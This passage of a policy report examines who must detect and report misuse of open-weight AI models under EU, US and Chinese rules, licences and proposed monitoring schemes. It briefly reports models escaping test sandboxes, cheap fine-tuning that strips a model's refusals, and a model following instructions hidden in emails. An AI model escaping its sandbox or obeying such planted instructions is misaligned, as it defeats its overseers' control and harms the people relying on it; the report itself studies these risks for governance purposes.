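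An entry can also introduce errors. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) has an AI-written summary that places the test in the UK. Apparently only the software was British, and an American company had set it up for its own test. The summary correctly states that the incident caused no direct harm. Counting incidents by country, or counting every "escape" as equally serious, would give a misleading result.

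Counts of incidents by developer have a similar problem, because a company that tests its models heavily and discloses the results will rank worse than one that does neither. The website Felony Bench tallies incidents in which models have left their test environments. Paganini reports that in August 2026 it listed seven each for OpenAI and Anthropic and one for Meta, and had just added Moonshot. Misbehaviour by private copies of Moonshot's models will appear there only if whoever runs them notices it and chooses to report it.

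A database would be more useful for studying open-weight models if each entry stated where the model ran and how investigators had identified it. "Unknown" should be one of the allowed answers, because a blank may mean only that nobody looked. The method of identification matters because, in the VAPT case, a database that copied the names from the server's log would list seven models, three of which could not have been running on that server.

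## What laws, licences and standards require of each party

Incident databases contain what companies, investigators and journalists choose to publish, but some laws now require companies to report serious incidents. In Europe and the United States, these duties fall mainly on developers of the largest models, who can no longer see how a model is used once they publish its weights. Hosting companies can see much more but have fewer duties. In China, the main binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, which are better placed to see how models are used.

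According to *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones, though the EU's AI Act does.

| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | Whom it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding; the EU can impose fines since August 2026 | Developers |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Makers and deployers of AI systems |
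| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Developers of the largest models |
| EU Digital Services Act | Binding | Sharing platforms |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Developers of the largest models |
| US federal review of frontier models | Voluntary | Developers, apparently only of closed models |
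| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | Binding since August 2023 | Companies serving the public |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance | Developers and open-source communities |

### Developers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for anyone who places a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, on the European market, including by offering its weights for download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which is roughly the amount used for a model with a billion parameters. The duties are to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.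 None of them involves monitoring how people use the model.

A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence does not have to write the documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and the developer does not charge for it. A developer that strictly limits use to discourage misuse may therefore find it harder to claim the exemption.

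The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply.

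Those duties include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, and tracking and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. If Heron took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must do all this even though anyone can download the weights. If it took 3 × 10²⁴, the developer has no duty to track incidents unless the Commission designates the model.

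### How a developer learns of an incident

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that chooses another method must show that the method is adequate. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code's rules on incidents, signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists further methods, including rewards for people who find faults, checks of code repositories and social media, and logs that protect users' privacy. An open-weight developer can do most of this, but it cannot log what happens on other people's machines.

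After a serious incident, the signatory must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The two-day limit applies to incidents affecting critical infrastructure. The signatory must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. It must keep the reports for at least five years.

These deadlines help only if someone identifies the model. CERT-UA named the Qwen model that the LAMEHUG malware used, so a developer in Alibaba's position could have learned of the attack from published reports. In the break-in Sysdig recorded in May 2026, nobody could tell which model the attacker's agent used. If it was an open-weight model running on a private machine, its developer would have had no way of knowing there was anything to report.

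According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that monitoring misuse after release is difficult for open-weight models, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Open release makes one of the Code's requirements easier to meet. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with few safeguards, and publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so.

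The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model recalled, though a recall would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), have until August 2027 to comply.

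### Developers in the United States and China

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). The developer of such a model must publish a report on it at release. The developer must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation.

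SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and making a model available to others counts as deploying it. But its definition of a critical safety incident suits closed models better. One category covers deaths or injuries that result from unauthorised access to a model's weights or unauthorised changes to them. Little access or modification is unauthorised when a developer has invited everyone to download and modify the weights. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An open-weight developer would have to report such harm if it discovered that its model was involved, but the law leaves out nearly all everyday misuse.

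From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers of similar size, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It does not exempt open-weight models either.

The Trump administration runs a safety review of the most capable models but has published very little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies. The review is voluntary, but MacCarthy notes that companies that refuse may face export controls or other measures. If this account is right, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 would be eligible for review, but a later Muse Spark with published weights would not.

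China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures, apply to those who offer a service to the public in mainland China. Publishing weights does not by itself bring a developer under them, so Z.AI has duties for its online chatbot that it does not have for a copy of GLM-5.3 that someone else runs on their own server.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework is not law and carries no penalties. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly, and specify who is responsible for security. People outside China have expected stricter rules since DeepSeek released R1, but Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases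 have continued.

### When an adapter takes on a developer's duties

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model rarely becomes responsible for it under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they count as a provider, the Act's term for a party with a developer's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only their own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

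The threshold protects small businesses from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. Heron was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so someone adapting it would need to use more than 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with about 2,200 hours of processor time. If each processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, that took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the amount that would make someone a provider of Heron. The person who uploads Heron Free therefore has no duty under these rules to test it, track its use or report what people do with it. SB 53 has a similar gap, because it counts the computing power that a developer has itself used.

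New EU bans can apply to adapters regardless of computing power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems built to make such material. They also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this and to correct observed or reported misuse.

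Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act generally exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those covered by its bans, transparency rules or rules on high-risk uses. The maker of an open-source "nudify" tool can therefore face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The regulation partly accounts for what a provider can do. Its introductory text lists abuse detection, filters and a complaints procedure among the possible safeguards. A provider that keeps control of a system, for example by running it through a website, could also be expected to follow and report methods of misuse. After an open-source release, corrective measures need only be reasonable for that kind of distribution. It is less clear how the bans apply to a file of weights, because the Act distinguishes a model from a system,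 which includes other parts such as a user interface. The image-editing tools that AI Forensics tested on Hugging Face look much more like systems than the LoRA files on Civitai do.

### Sharing platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act covers websites that store what their users upload, which should include sites for sharing models. It does not make them search for illegal files, and it prohibits EU governments from imposing a general duty to do so. A platform must let people report illegal content, deal with the reports and give the uploader reasons for any removal. It can lose its protection from liability if it knows that a file is illegal and leaves it up. If it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must tell the authorities. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

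All this depends on the file being illegal, and a model that no longer refuses requests usually is not. Someone who reports Heron Free to a platform may be reporting a breach of the site's own rules, which the platform can enforce as strictly or loosely as it likes, as long as it applies them fairly. The December bans should help people who complain about tools that digitally undress people, because they can now cite a specific prohibition.

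Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks that their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. If such a platform has a built-in AI system, the AI Office now supervises that system under the EU's amended rules, starting from the platform's own risk assessment and audits. Smaller platforms have none of these extra duties, even if they offer many dangerous models.

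Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required US platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act covers the images people post but does not require a platform to remove the model that made them, so after a woman has one picture taken down, others may still be downloading the model and using it to make more.

### Hosting companies

A company that runs other people's open-weight models could detect a good deal of misuse, but Western law seldom requires it to try. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models stay with the developer when a host rents out access to an unmodified copy. If the host offers its own chatbot or image generator, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable marks to the output. These transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, and systems already on the market had until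 2 December to add the marks. More than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on the subject by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The marks can help others recognise AI-generated content, but they do not show the host what a customer is doing with it.

The clearest duty in the United States concerns child sexual abuse material. Online services that learn of it on their systems must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Federal law does not require services to look for it, so a host that never screens requests may have nothing to report.

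European privacy law normally requires a company to tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data. The hosts whose intruders Dragos discovered may have had to report those break-ins if they handled Europeans' data. But no comparable deadline would have applied if the same hosts had discovered a customer using Heron to write fraudulent emails.

China's Interim Measures put the duty on the company offering the service. If the company discovers a user breaking the law with its model, it must respond, for example by warning the user, restricting their access or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds illegal output, it must stop the model from producing it, remove the output, correct the problem and report it. Authorities can order changes or suspend the service. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires companies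 that run networks to keep network logs for at least six months, though these need not include every prompt.

The Chinese rules are a much better fit for open-weight models in this respect, because they apply to whichever company can see how a model is being used. But "illegal" content in China includes political speech that would be lawful elsewhere, so the records a host keeps to catch fraudsters can also expose dissidents.

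### Deployers

The AI Act's duty to keep logs is not yet in force. Organisations that use AI for purposes the Act calls high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 99 Penalties* puts the maximum fine for breaking these duties at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

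These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after sale.

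The delay does not affect the freight firm, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act therefore does not require the firm to keep logs when it runs Heron as its payments agent. The firm still has good reasons to keep them, and its bank, insurer or auditor may require it to. Chinese law also requires little of the firm if its agent serves only its own staff, since the Interim Measures exclude companies that do not offer their model to the public.

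Home users have the fewest obligations. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Fraud and making child abuse images are still crimes, but no AI law requires home users to keep records that could be used as evidence against them.

### What the licences say

A developer can also try to restrict use by contract. Chae and colleagues recorded the licences and acceptable-use policies of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. An acceptable-use policy lists what users must not do with a model.

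| Terms on the model's page | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Permissive open-source licence without limits on use | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes a use policy | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 3.4% |
| Other licences | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% |

Only about one in five models had a use policy that its page mentioned. Alibaba has published one for Qwen, whose models make up 19.2% of the 500, but Chae and colleagues left it out because the models' pages and licences do not mention it. The number of times a model was downloaded explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information its page contained, but who developed it mattered a great deal.

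Responsible AI Licences, a common type of custom licence, usually add about 13 restrictions on use to otherwise open terms, according to CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch*. A court might not enforce them. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without asking them to accept anything, so a separate policy that removes some of those rights may contradict it. American courts have often declined to enforce terms that a website only links to, if users had no clear notice of them. Licences also rest largely on copyright, which may not protect a model's weights, because no human wrote them.

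Even if Heron's licence had none of these legal problems and plainly prohibited fraud, the developer would still have to find out that someone had used Heron for fraud, identify them and prove it. It could then only terminate the fraudster's licence, which would not stop their copy from working. Chae and colleagues list this lack of any practical means to detect or remedy misuse as a weakness separate from the legal ones.

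A use policy works better against companies that can be found and have something to lose. A hosting company that advertises Heron for writing fraudulent emails is easy to find, and a letter from the developer's lawyers may be enough to make it stop. The policy also gives a sharing platform a reason to remove a derivative model that openly breaks it.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

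Restrictions are easy to lose when people modify a model, because the licence is text on a web page, separate from the weights, and anyone who adapts the model has to copy it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the public Hugging Face pages of 2,142,823 models in October 2025 and reconstructed about a million links between models and their derivatives. They then took 1,916 original models whose pages restricted use on ethical grounds and followed their 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

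Visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. Each generation therefore kept about 59% of what the previous one had, and after three generations a fifth of models would still show a restriction. Derivatives of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all lost much of this evidence, at somewhat different rates. In a sample checked by people, 96% of the restrictions the detection program reported were real, and it found 91% of those present.

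Xu and colleagues also found that the public pages let a reader determine the restrictions on only 38% of direct derivatives. The share rose above half at times between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call seven generations the "governance horizon", the point at which fewer than 20% of models remain auditable. The 38% is probably the more important figure, since a regulator would already have difficulty auditing direct derivatives. The uneven path also suggests that the result depends on which model families happen to have long chains of derivatives.

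People who merged models published the result under permissive terms 6.6% of the time when only some of the parent models had restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all of them did. The difference remained after Xu and colleagues adjusted for the merged model's age and number of parents, but it is small, and they caution that other factors may explain part of it.

They found no such collapse among packages on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, where licence terms weakened at first but did not keep weakening with each step. Software packages usually refer to the packages they need, so those packages stay in place with their licences. A derivative model, however, contains its parent's weights and can be published without any statement of where they came from.

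A licence restriction may still apply when the notice is missing. If Heron's licence binds everyone who uses its derivatives, it may bind someone who downloads a compressed copy with an empty description. But that person may never have heard of the restriction, which would give them a good argument in court. A lineage test could establish that the copy came from Heron, but somebody would still have to look up Heron's terms and decide whether they applied.

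### A fine-tuned model, rented servers and a dishonest customer

Suppose a software company called Quill downloads the open-weight model Heron, fine-tunes it to write business letters, runs it on rented servers, and sells it to the public as an online service. One customer uses it to write thousands of emails that appear to come from a bank, and several people lose their savings. Quill could find the customer's requests in its logs, if it keeps any. The server company can see how busy its machines are but normally does not read what runs on them, and Heron's developer sees none of this activity.

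| Where the service operates | Who must look for the fraud | Who must report it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Nobody under the AI Act | Probably nobody |
| California | Nobody under SB 53 | Nobody, as the harm is far below a catastrophe |
| New York | Nobody | Nobody, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force |
| Mainland China | Quill is responsible for illegal content, so it has reason to look | Quill, once it discovers the fraud |

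In the EU, Quill's fine-tuning is far too small to give it a developer's duties, and a letter-writing service is not a high-risk use. Quill must tell customers that they are using AI and mark the text as AI-generated, but the fraudster can remove the mark by retyping an email or having another model reword it. If Heron counts as a model with systemic risk, its developer must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to property. Whether several emptied bank accounts qualify is debatable, and the developer would first have to hear about them from Quill, the police or the press.

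Now suppose the customer uses Quill's service to help write malware that shuts down a regional power supply. This is a serious incident, and a developer that had signed the Code would have two days to report it after learning that Heron was involved. The evidence is in Quill's logs, but the AI Act doesn't require Quill to send it to the developer. In California, SB 53 would apply only if Heron exceeded that law's higher threshold and the damage was catastrophic. In all these places, Quill would be subject to ordinary rules on evidence once the police arrived with a court order.

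If Quill had built an image generator instead, and the customer had used it to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, Quill would be breaking the EU's new ban if such pictures were a foreseeable result and it had no reasonable safeguards. The ban also requires safeguards to correct misuse that people report. It would apply to the customer only if their use went beyond purely personal, non-professional activity, though other laws, including criminal law, might apply to a private user. US law would require Quill to report the picture to the national centre if it showed a child and Quill knew about it.

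Liability law, not reporting duties, determines who must compensate the victims. They can sue the fraudster if he is found, and might sue Quill for negligence if it had ignored clear warnings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive because the directive treats software as a product. It will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will be able to claim without proving that the maker was careless, but they must show that the product was defective. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money sent to a fraudster. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so Heron's developer may be exempt even where Quill is not.

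Heron's licence might also let the developer end Quill's right to use the model, if the licence required Quill to pass on a use policy and Quill had failed to do so. Quill, as an established business, would probably comply. The customer could then download Heron Free and carry on at home, where nobody would have a duty to notice, even under the Chinese rules.

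## Proposals for dividing the work of detection

Nobody in Europe or the United States has a clear legal duty to look for a fraudster like Quill's customer, and experts have not agreed on who should. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 and list "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question. Participants also asked who could act on a problem once someone had found it, and where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

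Information often fails to reach the party that needs it. A developer learns how a customer's product uses its model only if the customer monitors that use and reports back. The customer's records may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent. Companies also have little to gain from sharing. Buyers may not want to pay for monitoring, and disclosing an incident can create legal trouble. One participant said many organisations were not checking whether people had fine-tuned their models to make child sexual abuse material.

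The consultation covered the monitoring of individual AI systems and left out the wider ecosystem, such as how many people adopt a model. That exclusion matters a great deal for open weights, because the freight firm could follow every suggestion about monitoring its own copy of Heron and still nobody would know how many other copies existed. Rao and colleagues do list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier, and one participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

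The workshops gathered these opinions in April and May 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants said they were academic researchers, and only about 24 said they worked for computing providers or hosting platforms, which observe the most use of the models. The workshops are better evidence of which problems remain unsolved than of which solution would work.

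### Developers before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access, monitor use or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to do most of their work before release. Some protections, such as filtering harmful material out of the training data, are also possible only then. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, this filtering was more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. An attacker can easily remove a model's refusals, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes more work. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

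To decide on a release, Tse and colleagues consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh society's resilience. The result puts it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
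| Yellow | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | Suspend the release |

Because a developer cannot monitor an open model, a capability that would be tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous to release in an open one. The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be for open models, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) could make part of this judgement less vague. It proposes using research on terrorism and cybersecurity to sort potential attackers into tiers on several attributes, so that developers can design tests around particular kinds of attacker.

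Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows how a staged release can give a developer time to evaluate a model's safety before publishing its weights. The company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Subscribers could already use it online, and Z.AI reported that it had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026). The company spent two extra weeks on safety evaluation and published the weights on 28 August.

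During those two weeks, Z.AI could monitor its online service for misuse, as a central operator can. That was probably too little time for the maintainers of 269 projects to fix the flaws and for users to install the fixes. The extra evaluation also did not make the safeguards durable, since Anthropic later removed them cheaply.

Z.AI's licence also requires organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service, the technology news site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This covers the hosts most likely to have security staff already, but not the small ones that a fraudster might prefer.

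One developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that withholding weights may also push people towards less visible alternatives, citing a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is about workplace bans, so it is only indirect evidence of what people would do if a developer withheld a model.

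### Identity checks by platforms and hosts

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Casper, Kamachee and colleagues examine how errors by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack.

Distributors matter because people who run their own models often get them from the same place. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the program llama.cpp, describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" because it stores models, converts their files and connects to the programs that load them. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift to distribution platforms and deployers once a developer has lost control of a model.

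The idea of identity checks comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who is opening an account. Egan and Heim proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development, and *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the argument to companies that provide the computing power to run models. Such a host might check an identity document and a payment method, ask a large customer about its plans, and keep a record. If police later traced fraudulent emails to an account, the host could tell them whose it was. A banned customer would also find it harder to return under another name. However, an identity check would not show what a customer intends to do, and a fraudster could use someone else's documents.

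How much a company can monitor depends on what it sells. A company that runs the model for its customers can screen their requests automatically. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests keeping and inspecting particular logs only when a highly precise detector flags a specific kind of misuse, such as work on pathogens. If the customer instead rents a bare machine and installs the model on it, the company normally sees none of the requests. Screening them might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data while hiding it from the machine's owner.

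The company could still look for unusual patterns in processor use. These might reveal an unexpectedly large operation, but they would be less useful for detecting fraud, because a model uses much the same arithmetic to write an honest letter as a fraudulent one.

Privacy is a greater obstacle to monitoring users' requests than to checks on training. Such monitoring affects everyone who uses a model, whereas few companies train very large models, and a regulator can ask about their computing power without reading anyone's conversations. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that efficient open-weight models make checks at large cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run the models elsewhere.

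### Deployers

A hosting company that sees Heron change a supplier's bank details has no easy way to tell whether the supplier asked for the change, but the freight firm can phone the supplier to find out. Deployers' knowledge of context is the best argument for making them responsible for monitoring, and it fits Rao and colleagues' finding that what to monitor depends heavily on how an organisation uses its system.

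Many deployers are poorly equipped to detect dangerous behaviour. Workshop participants described difficulty hiring qualified people and training existing staff, and some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. A small firm that installs an agent to save a clerk's salary is unlikely to hire a specialist to monitor it. Even a careful firm sees only its own copy of the model, and it has little reason to tell outsiders about a fault once it has fixed its own system.

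### Governments and the policymaking runway

In 2024 NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the US government monitor the whole ecosystem. For each risk, officials would choose early indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. They would then collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the benefits.

Officials worried about models that write working exploits could track the scores of the best closed models, because open models will probably reach the same scores later. They might warn software companies when scores reach a certain level, and consider restricting the release of weights at a higher one. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can remove the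 capability from an open model afterwards.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out restricting them later. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. President Trump rescinded the executive order that called for the study in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable US framework specifically governed open-weight models. The current voluntary federal review apparently excludes them.

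Parts of the plan survive in the work of CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, such as their joint test of Kimi K3, which AISI published. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

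Four to seven months may be enough to warn companies and fix important software, but few legislatures could pass a new law in that time. A government that wants to use these months therefore needs its thresholds and legal powers in place beforehand. It also needs other governments to cooperate, because people can download a model from abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest and makes tools for tracing harmful models a research priority.

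A government still depends on reports from hosts, deployers and victims to learn how many people are misusing a model, because capability tests cannot show this.

### Added risk and defence at the point of harm

Some researchers think the debate pays too much attention to what a model can do and too little to what its release changes. They compare the harm expected after release with the harm expected without it:

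Added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a fraudster can already get equally good emails from another free model, publishing Heron adds little danger. Comparing a new model with those already available keeps people from blaming it for existing dangers and helps them decide where to concentrate effort. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and monitoring for open models that outperform the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them.

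Comparing open and closed models as if they were equally available to an attacker can be misleading. A closed model may write better exploits, but its operator can refuse the request, see the attempt and ban the account. An open model with slightly lower scores could therefore add considerable risk. Tse and colleagues also note that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the tools already available.

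Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model lets attackers succeed 5% more often than the previous one. Few people would block a release over a 5% increase, but after ten releases attackers would succeed 63% more often than at the start, and after twenty, 165% more often. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor would reveal the trend. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative change.

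People who accept the added-risk argument often favour defence at the point of harm. NTIA suggests better filters against targeted fraudulent emails, limits on dangerous physical materials, and support for victims. None of these measures depends on identifying the model. But they leave potential victims to pay for protection against tools that others have released. Defenders also need warning of new threats, so they still depend on somebody testing models and reporting new methods.

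### Willing, negligent and hostile operators

Each proposal relies to a different extent on the person or firm running the model.

| Proposal | Willing operator | Negligent operator | Hostile operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer acts before release | Gets a tested model and clear warnings | Keeps the built-in protections unless fine-tuning weakens them | Can remove refusals, but may have to supply knowledge the model never learned |
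| Hosts check customers and monitor use | Finds and stops some misusers | May start checking if the law requires it | Skips the checks, or runs the model privately |
| Deployers monitor | Catches many of its agent's errors | Leaves the logs unread | Has no reason to report itself |
| Government tracks models | Acts on warnings | May ignore warnings unless a regulator follows up | Ignores them, though potential victims can prepare |
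| Defence at the point of harm | Has a second line of protection | Causes less damage to others | May fail even without cooperating with anyone |

These proposals give outsiders almost no way to intervene while hostile operators are running a model on their own machines. The useful measures against such operators apply before they obtain the weights or after their actions reach someone else. A new duty would have the most effect on negligent operators.

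### A shared incident-reporting body

Several of the proposals would work better if companies told one another what they found. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, there is no central entity for reporting flaws in AI and no infrastructure for responding collectively to serious ones. Existing incident databases use different criteria. Tse and colleagues recommend shared early warnings and incident response but don't specify how to organise them.

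Suppose a hosting company's detector flags a customer who is using Heron to write emails impersonating a bank. The host should investigate before reporting, because submitting raw alarms from a detector with the error rates assumed earlier could add about 10,000 innocent people a day to a shared list. Once it has confirmed the fraud, the host reports the model's name and version, where the model ran, how investigators identified it, and what harm occurred. The report also includes the instruction that produced the emails, with personal details removed. The host keeps the full conversations, and police can ask a court for them.

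Banks, victims, deployers, platforms and researchers can also submit reports, even if they cannot name the model.

Staff at the body then check the report and separate technical evidence from evidence about a person. The reused instruction is not by itself evidence against anyone, so the body can send it to all its members, and each host can search its own records for the same text. A match might be innocent, for example if a bank is using the text to train its staff, so the host has to read the surrounding conversation before acting.

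Hosts could link accounts at different companies by comparing codes computed from customers' payment card numbers using a secret key. Matching codes would show that the same card was used, without either host revealing the card number. Whoever held the key could try card numbers until one produced a matching code, so members might split the key among several organisations. Linking accounts would let investigators combine weak signs, as in the example of one person using five hosts.

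Each member acts within its existing powers. A host can restrict an account, a sharing platform can remove a file, a bank can delay a payment, and Heron's developer can warn users or publish a corrected version. The reporting body should not be able to ban anyone. A matching card should prompt a review of the account rather than automatic closure, because the card may have been stolen from another victim.

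People also need a way to challenge reports about them. If a challenge succeeds, the body should send a correction to everyone who received the report. Old entries should expire unless someone reconfirms them. To protect privacy, public reports should contain only totals and approximate dates.

This arrangement suits misbehaviour better than misuse. If fifty firms report that Heron follows instructions hidden in emails, the developer can recognise a common fault and publish a correction without anyone having to identify a customer or prove criminal intent. For misuse, the body has to weigh the chance of stopping a fraudster against the harm of accusing the wrong person.

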